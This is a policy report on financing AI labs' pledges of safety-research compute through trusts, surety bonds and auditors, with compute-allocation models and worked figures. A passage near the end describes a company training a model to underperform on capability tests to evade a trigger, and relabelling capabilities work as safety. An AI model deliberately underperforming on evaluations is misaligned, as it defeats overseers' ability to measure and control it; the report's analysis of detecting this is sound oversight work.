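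The company initially gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI during that period, and also runs the model with 25 per cent.

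If *x* is the share of compute for capability research and *K* the total, capability *F* grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *φ*(*F*) rises as better models speed up research. Because of the square root, halving *x* slows progress to 71 per cent of its previous pace, not to half.

Safety knowledge *S* grows at the monthly rate

d*S*/d*t* = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)),

where *s* is the share of compute for safety. Half of the learning at the initial 5 per cent share would happen without any dedicated compute. Raising *s* to 14.8 per cent makes learning about 36 per cent faster. The danger at a given level of capability is multiplied by *e*^(−*S*), so a year of learning cuts it to 36 per cent of its original level at the lower share and 25 per cent at the higher one.

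The regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe without taking too much from customers or letting a rival overtake the company. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance may arrive more than a year late. Within these limits, the regulator can set a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent by taking compute from customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

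To test early commitment, Gan makes the regulator choose a constant rule before it knows which of 13 versions of safety research is the true one. In some versions the research is unproductive or its results transfer poorly to stronger models. In others, danger continues after the 18 months or safety research benefits from the growth in total compute. The regulator picks the rule *d* that minimises its worst "regret",

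max over *θ* of [*P*(*d*, *θ*) − *P*\*(*θ*)],

where *θ* is the version, *P* the chance of catastrophe under the rule, and *P*\* the lowest chance that an informed regulator could have achieved with a constant rule.

In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, committing early raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points at any budget Gan tried. The increase was small because the rule's cost to customers does not depend on how well the safety research works. The regulator knows its budget, and roughly the same allocation is best whether or not the research is productive.

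The exception is research that makes AI both safer and more capable. In three of the versions, a unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Shifting compute to safety then hurts customers less than the regulator feared, so the regulator could have set a larger safety share. In the main case, committing early leaves the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing in advance whether safety research also advances capability would remove this gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

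This suggests that a bond should fix a minimum share early and allow for reviews of which projects count towards it. A contract that also fixed the definition of safety research could go badly wrong, because mixed projects matter most in the model and are already the hardest for auditors to classify.

A constant safety share of 14.5 per cent has low regret but can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. The chance is 31 per cent if safety research is 1.5 times as productive as Gan assumes, and 97 per cent if it is a quarter as productive. The model also rests on assumed dangers and includes only one company, using a deadline to represent its rivals. A real company would worry about a rival that had made no such promise. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too.

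Gan's comparison also leaves out rules that vary the safety share over time, which do better than constant shares. When customers supply the extra compute, the best rule tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and reduces that share as capability grows. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best constant share with the same loss to customers. Early research protects more of the dangerous period, and customers lose less from it because the company's models and total compute are still growing.

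In Gan's model, the obligation to spend more on safety should begin when AI automates coding, at the start of the 18 months. A promise that took effect only after clear evidence of danger would miss the months when extra safety research does the most good.

### Small companies and empty compliance

Requiring a large deposit could protect the biggest AI companies from competition. When the Texas insurance rule drove out small drillers, there were many larger firms to take their place, but far fewer companies work at the frontier of AI. In an article on insurance markets, Trout warns that if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, the largest companies will insure themselves, while smaller ones will go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums.

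The requirement could apply only above a certain level of compute, as Trout's indemnity fees would, and rise in proportion to compute. This would avoid a flaw in the NRC formula, which treats small reactors like much larger ones. A small company would still pay more per dollar of bond if it had to borrow at a higher interest rate.

Companies could also share the burden through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout prefers this to captives because no single company would control the board, and the members could fund research that benefits them all. But the members would need to be able to survive one another's failures, and West Virginia's coal companies showed how easily businesses in the same market can fail together.

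Another worry is that companies will satisfy the auditor without making anything safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risks. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, agrees that insurers could fail to do this but thinks they can do better. Cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires, and now they continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which was much closer to the truth than the government's estimate of once in 20,000.

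Continuous monitoring of compute would catch a company that diverted its safety chips to another project, but not one that ran worthless safety experiments on them, because the logged hours would look the same. Requiring companies to put their own money into jointly funded projects, as in Trout's matching fund, gives them some reason to choose useful research. Independent researchers could also review a sample of the work before the trustee refunded any of the bond.

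A guarantor might find it cheaper to dispute a default than to prevent one. Trout describes cyber insurers that provided lawyers to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. A surety for safety research could likewise spend money disputing what counts as research. One safeguard would be to copy the NRC's rule that a surety must pay in full if it withdraws without a replacement, even if nobody has proved a default.

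## A worked example: securing a pledge of safety compute

Suppose an AI company spends $50 billion a year on compute, about a quarter more than Anthropic's bill for July to September 2026 implies for a full year. It gives 5 per cent to safety research and pledges to raise that share to 25 per cent for 18 months after a trigger. The company, its pledge and the trust that secures it are this report's own illustration. The extra research costs

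(0.25 − 0.05) × $50 billion × 1.5 years = $15 billion.

The company pays into a segregated trust before the trigger. After the trigger, it does the research itself, and the trustee reimburses it each month once an auditor has confirmed the work. If the company stops, the trustee spends the remaining money on outside researchers. The figures are for a company whose compute stays constant. If its compute doubled before the trigger, the pledge would cost twice as much and the payments would have to rise to match.

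### A trigger in month 10

The company plans 24 equal monthly payments of $625 million. The example ignores returns because, at 2 per cent a year, they would add only about $290 million.

The trigger comes in month 10, when the trust holds $6.25 billion and $8.75 billion is still to be paid. The extra research costs $833 million a month for 18 months, which the balance and the 14 remaining payments would cover in full. If the company stops paying when it stops working, the trustee can fund only seven and a half months of the extra research.

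A surety could guarantee the unpaid part of the pledge. The guarantee would start at nearly $15 billion and shrink by $625 million with each payment. In month 10 it would be $8.75 billion, enough to cover the shortfall.

Now suppose the price of compute doubles before the trustee has to buy any:

| What the trustee can spend | Extra research at the planned price | Extra research at double the price |
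|---|---|---|
| $6.25 billion from the trust | 7.5 months | 3.75 months |
| $15 billion from the trust and the guarantee | 18 months | 9 months |

The guarantee is in dollars, but the company pledged computing power. Even with the full $15 billion, the trustee can buy only half of what the company promised.

A doubling in price is plausible given recent trends. The spot price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 28 per cent between May and November 2026, according to *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a news item from the Chinese business site TMTPost. At that pace, the price would be up by half in month 10 and would double after about 17 months, while the research was still under way. Six months is a short record to extrapolate from, but it is of the same order as the length of the pledge.

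The increase might barely affect the company itself. Gan notes from Anthropic's filing that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the capacity. A company with such commitments could keep its pledge at roughly the planned cost, whereas a trustee stepping in after a default would pay the new price. A regulator that takes over a mine's reclamation also pays more than the company would, but White and colleagues assumed that its costs were 30 per cent higher, rather than the 100 per cent in this example.

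One remedy is to set the trust's target in chip-hours and adjust the payments as the price moves. The contract would have to name its price index. In mid-October 2026, an hour on Nvidia's older H100 chip cost $2.74 by an index of actual transactions and $3.53 by the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip-hour target that costs $15 billion at the transaction price would cost $19.3 billion at the advertised rate. The choice of chip also matters because B200 prices have risen clearly faster than those of older chips.

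The trust could instead buy capacity as the payments come in. Prices for 24-month contracts rose by only 14 per cent over the same six months, and the price of a contract does not rise once it is signed. The trust could rent the capacity back to the company until the trigger. It would bear the risk that the chips were out of date by then and would need a lease that the company could not extend.

### A bond large enough to deter

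The arithmetic so far covers only whether the trustee could pay for the research. The company's choice between doing the research and defaulting depends on what else it could do with the compute.

Let *C* be the cost of the compute that the company owes to safety research. Each dollar of it is worth *v* to the company in capabilities work and *s* in safety work. The value of safety work is above zero because the research makes products more reliable and may prevent an expensive accident. If the company keeps its promise, it gains *sC* and gets its bond *B* back. If it diverts the compute, it gains *vC* and loses the bond. It therefore keeps the promise if

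*B* ≥ (*v* − *s*) · *C*.

The basic incentive condition for a mine is the special case in which *v* is 1, because the operator keeps the cash, and *s* is 0, because reclamation is worth nothing to it. Other losses from defaulting reduce the bond required, as they do for a mine.

With *C* at $15 billion and *s* at 0.3, the bond has to be at least this large:

| Value of a diverted dollar (*v*) | Minimum bond |
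|---|---|
| 1.0 | $10.5 billion |
| 1.3 | $15 billion |
| 1.5 | $18 billion |
| 3.0 | $40.5 billion |

A bond equal to the cost of the work is enough only while *v* is 1.3 or less. In a race, *v* may be much higher. Suppose that reaching some capability first is worth $450 billion, and that moving the $15 billion into capabilities work raises the company's chance of being first by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is $45 billion, so *v* is 3. A company that had posted $15 billion would forfeit it and still be $25.5 billion better off than if it had kept its promise.

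*v* is also likely to rise between the pledge and the trigger, as rivals get closer and better models make each unit of research compute more productive. A bond that was large enough when the company signed could then be too small when it was needed. Similar pledges by rivals would ease the company's fear of being overtaken, but it would still be tempted to pull ahead.

Gradual funding weakens deterrence further. In month 10 the company has only $6.25 billion at stake, which is enough only if *v* is below about 0.72. The surety's guarantee raises the stake to $15 billion if the company must repay whatever the surety pays out. Once the research is under way, the bond can shrink as the remaining work does. After nine months *C* is $7.5 billion, and at *v* = 3 the bond can fall to $20.25 billion.

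Nobody outside the company can observe *v*, and the company has an incentive to understate it when negotiating the bond. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights from its safety research in its best models. The same auditors could estimate what diverted compute would be worth to the company. Their estimate would be rough, but the table shows how much depends on it.

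### Could sureties write it?

The US Treasury limits a single bond to a tenth of the surety's capital and surplus, a rule that dates from 1906 (Federal Register, 2022). A surety may write a larger bond if it protects the excess through co-insurance, reinsurance or another approved method (U.S. Treasury, *Department Circular 570*, 2026). A private trust would not have to follow the Treasury's limits, but they show how much of one risk a prudent surety can carry.

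ACE American Insurance Company had a limit of $494 million in the U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024). Liberty Mutual's was $1.146 billion in April 2013, according to NASBP's *U.S. Treasury List Changes*, a notice from a trade association for people who sell surety bonds. Limits change every year, and other companies may have higher ones now, but these two give the scale:

| Sum to guarantee | Sureties needed at $494 million each | Sureties needed at $1.146 billion each |
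|---|---|---|
| $8.75 billion (the gap in month 10) | 18 | 8 |
| $15 billion (the cost of the work) | 31 | 14 |
| $18 billion (deterrence at *v* = 1.5) | 37 | 16 |
| $40.5 billion (deterrence at *v* = 3) | 82 | 36 |

Reinsurers could take on part of the risk, but they have limits too. The U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Reinsurer Companies* (2025) gives a limit of $464 million for Odyssey Reinsurance Company. The U.S. Treasury's *List of Admitted Reinsurers* (2026) covers 54 other companies, which may reinsure sureties' private business but not federal bonds. If all 54 put a tenth of their surplus behind this one pledge, they would cover about $11.9 billion of the $15 billion, and almost half of that would come from two companies, Factory Mutual and Columbia.

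Sureties could thus plausibly split the gap in month 10. A $40.5 billion bond for one company would need a syndicate of dozens, and other AI companies would want bonds too. Five similar pledges would total $75 billion before any allowance for deterrence. If all five used the same capability index, the pledges could be triggered within months of one another, and any defaults could also occur within months of one another.

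The premium is a smaller obstacle. At the 2.5 per cent rate used for mines, a $40.5 billion bond would cost about $1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of the company's compute spending. A surety would probably charge more because it would have no record of such defaults to study.

Large AI companies may have to put up most of the security themselves. The $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 is more than three times the largest bond in the table. Cash in the trust ties up the company's capital, but it does not depend on the insurance market. This company could sensibly deposit a large amount of cash at the start and have sureties guarantee only the remaining payments.

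### Terms for the trust

| Term | What the contract would provide |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The obligation starts when the company's strongest model, released or not, reaches a set score on an outside index, or when the auditor finds that AI has automated the company's coding, whichever comes first. |
| Auditor | The trustee chooses and pays an auditor, who can see all compute logs and test unreleased models. |
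| Eligible work | Safety research counts if the company publishes the code and results, apart from redactions that the auditor approves. The total must reach 25 per cent of all compute. |
| Default | If the company falls short and does not make up the difference within 30 days, the trustee pays outside research groups that the contract names. They already have access to the models. |
| End date | The company gets any remaining money back after 18 months of confirmed work, or after five years without a trigger. An unresolved dispute stops the clock. |

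The trigger needs to leave time for the research. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), the LessWrong proposal for a 25 per cent share, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The proposal cites a rating of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top experts. A trigger at 205 would leave only five points before that level, a gap that used to correspond to one doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. An 18-month programme that began at 205 might still be running when the more dangerous systems arrived. The second trigger in the table is meant to come earlier, at the point where the obligation begins in Gan's model. IFP, a US think tank, also proposes thresholds based on automated AI research, after which companies would have incentives to move resources out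 of the riskiest activities.

Auditors, at least, should soon be in place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have also agreed to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. These commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. Under the trust's terms, the company would still pay for the auditor but could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

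#### A disputed trigger

In month 10 the auditor finds that an unreleased model has passed the threshold, and the company disagrees. If nothing happens until arbitrators rule four months later, the company keeps $3.3 billion of compute in capabilities work. At *v* = 3 that delay is worth $9 billion to the company, so it would profit from contesting even an obvious trigger.

The company should therefore have to start the research at once, and a panel should rule within 30 days. A false alarm would then mean a month of extra safety work, at a net loss to the company of about $1 billion at *v* = 1.5 and $2.25 billion at *v* = 3. That is a serious loss to impose by mistake, but counting the month towards the eventual 18 months would offset part of it.

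A company might also avoid the trigger by training a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly. Private test questions would make the index harder to game. The second trigger also offers some protection, because a company that relies on AI to write its code will find it hard to hide that from an auditor who can read the logs.

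#### Relabelled work

The company reports a safety share of 25 per cent, but some of that work is capabilities research labelled as safety. If the auditor's measurements can be wrong by 6 per cent of all compute, the margin of error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve, the company could divert up to $4.5 billion of the extra $15 billion without anybody being able to prove it. At *v* = 3, diverting that much is worth $12.2 billion to the company.

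Suppose the trustee holds back a fifth of every refund until a later review, for a total of $3 billion by the end. Even if the review were certain to catch the company, losing the full $3 billion would not outweigh a gain of $12.2 billion.

Publication works better because it lowers *v*. As the AI Futures Project points out, a company that did capabilities research with this compute would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. If publishing cut the value of a relabelled dollar from 3 to 0.5, diverting $4.5 billion would gain the company only $0.9 billion. The $3 billion holdback would then be enough if the review had at least a 30 per cent chance of catching the company.

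The rule may lead a company to keep its best production code out of research that it has to publish, and the research would then reveal less about its most dangerous models. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and would let researchers ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. It would start with a requirement of about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the requirement to 25 per cent once the procedure worked. This approach would suit the company in the example, which could publish the research done with its existing 5 per cent in the months before the trigger. It and the auditor could then settle most arguments about redaction before the larger amount was at stake.

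#### Insolvency

The company files for bankruptcy in month 16, six months into the research. It has paid in $10 billion and received $5 billion in refunds, so the trust holds $5 billion. The remaining 12 months of work would cost $10 billion at the planned price. The surety owes the missing $5 billion, so the trustee can continue the research. If the company failed because demand for AI had collapsed, compute might be cheaper than planned.

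The creditors will try to recover the money in the trust. All the payments fall within the two years before the filing, so creditors could ask a court to reverse them. The payments are easier to defend if the company was solvent when it made them and received something in return, such as a licence or a customer contract that required the pledge. A purely voluntary pledge looks more like a gift. Depositing most of the money early, while the company is plainly healthy, guards against creditors' claims as well as an early trigger.

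Creditors can claim any refund the company could have claimed, so the contract should end the company's right to refunds when it stops doing the research. A clause that ended this right because the company filed for bankruptcy would be more open to challenge.

The models may be the most valuable asset in the estate. If a competitor buys them free of the pledge, it can use them for capabilities research at full speed, while the trustee's outside groups lose their access. The pledge would have to bind whoever acquires the models, as a reactor's licence binds its new owner. A contract between the company and a trustee may not be able to do that without a supporting law.
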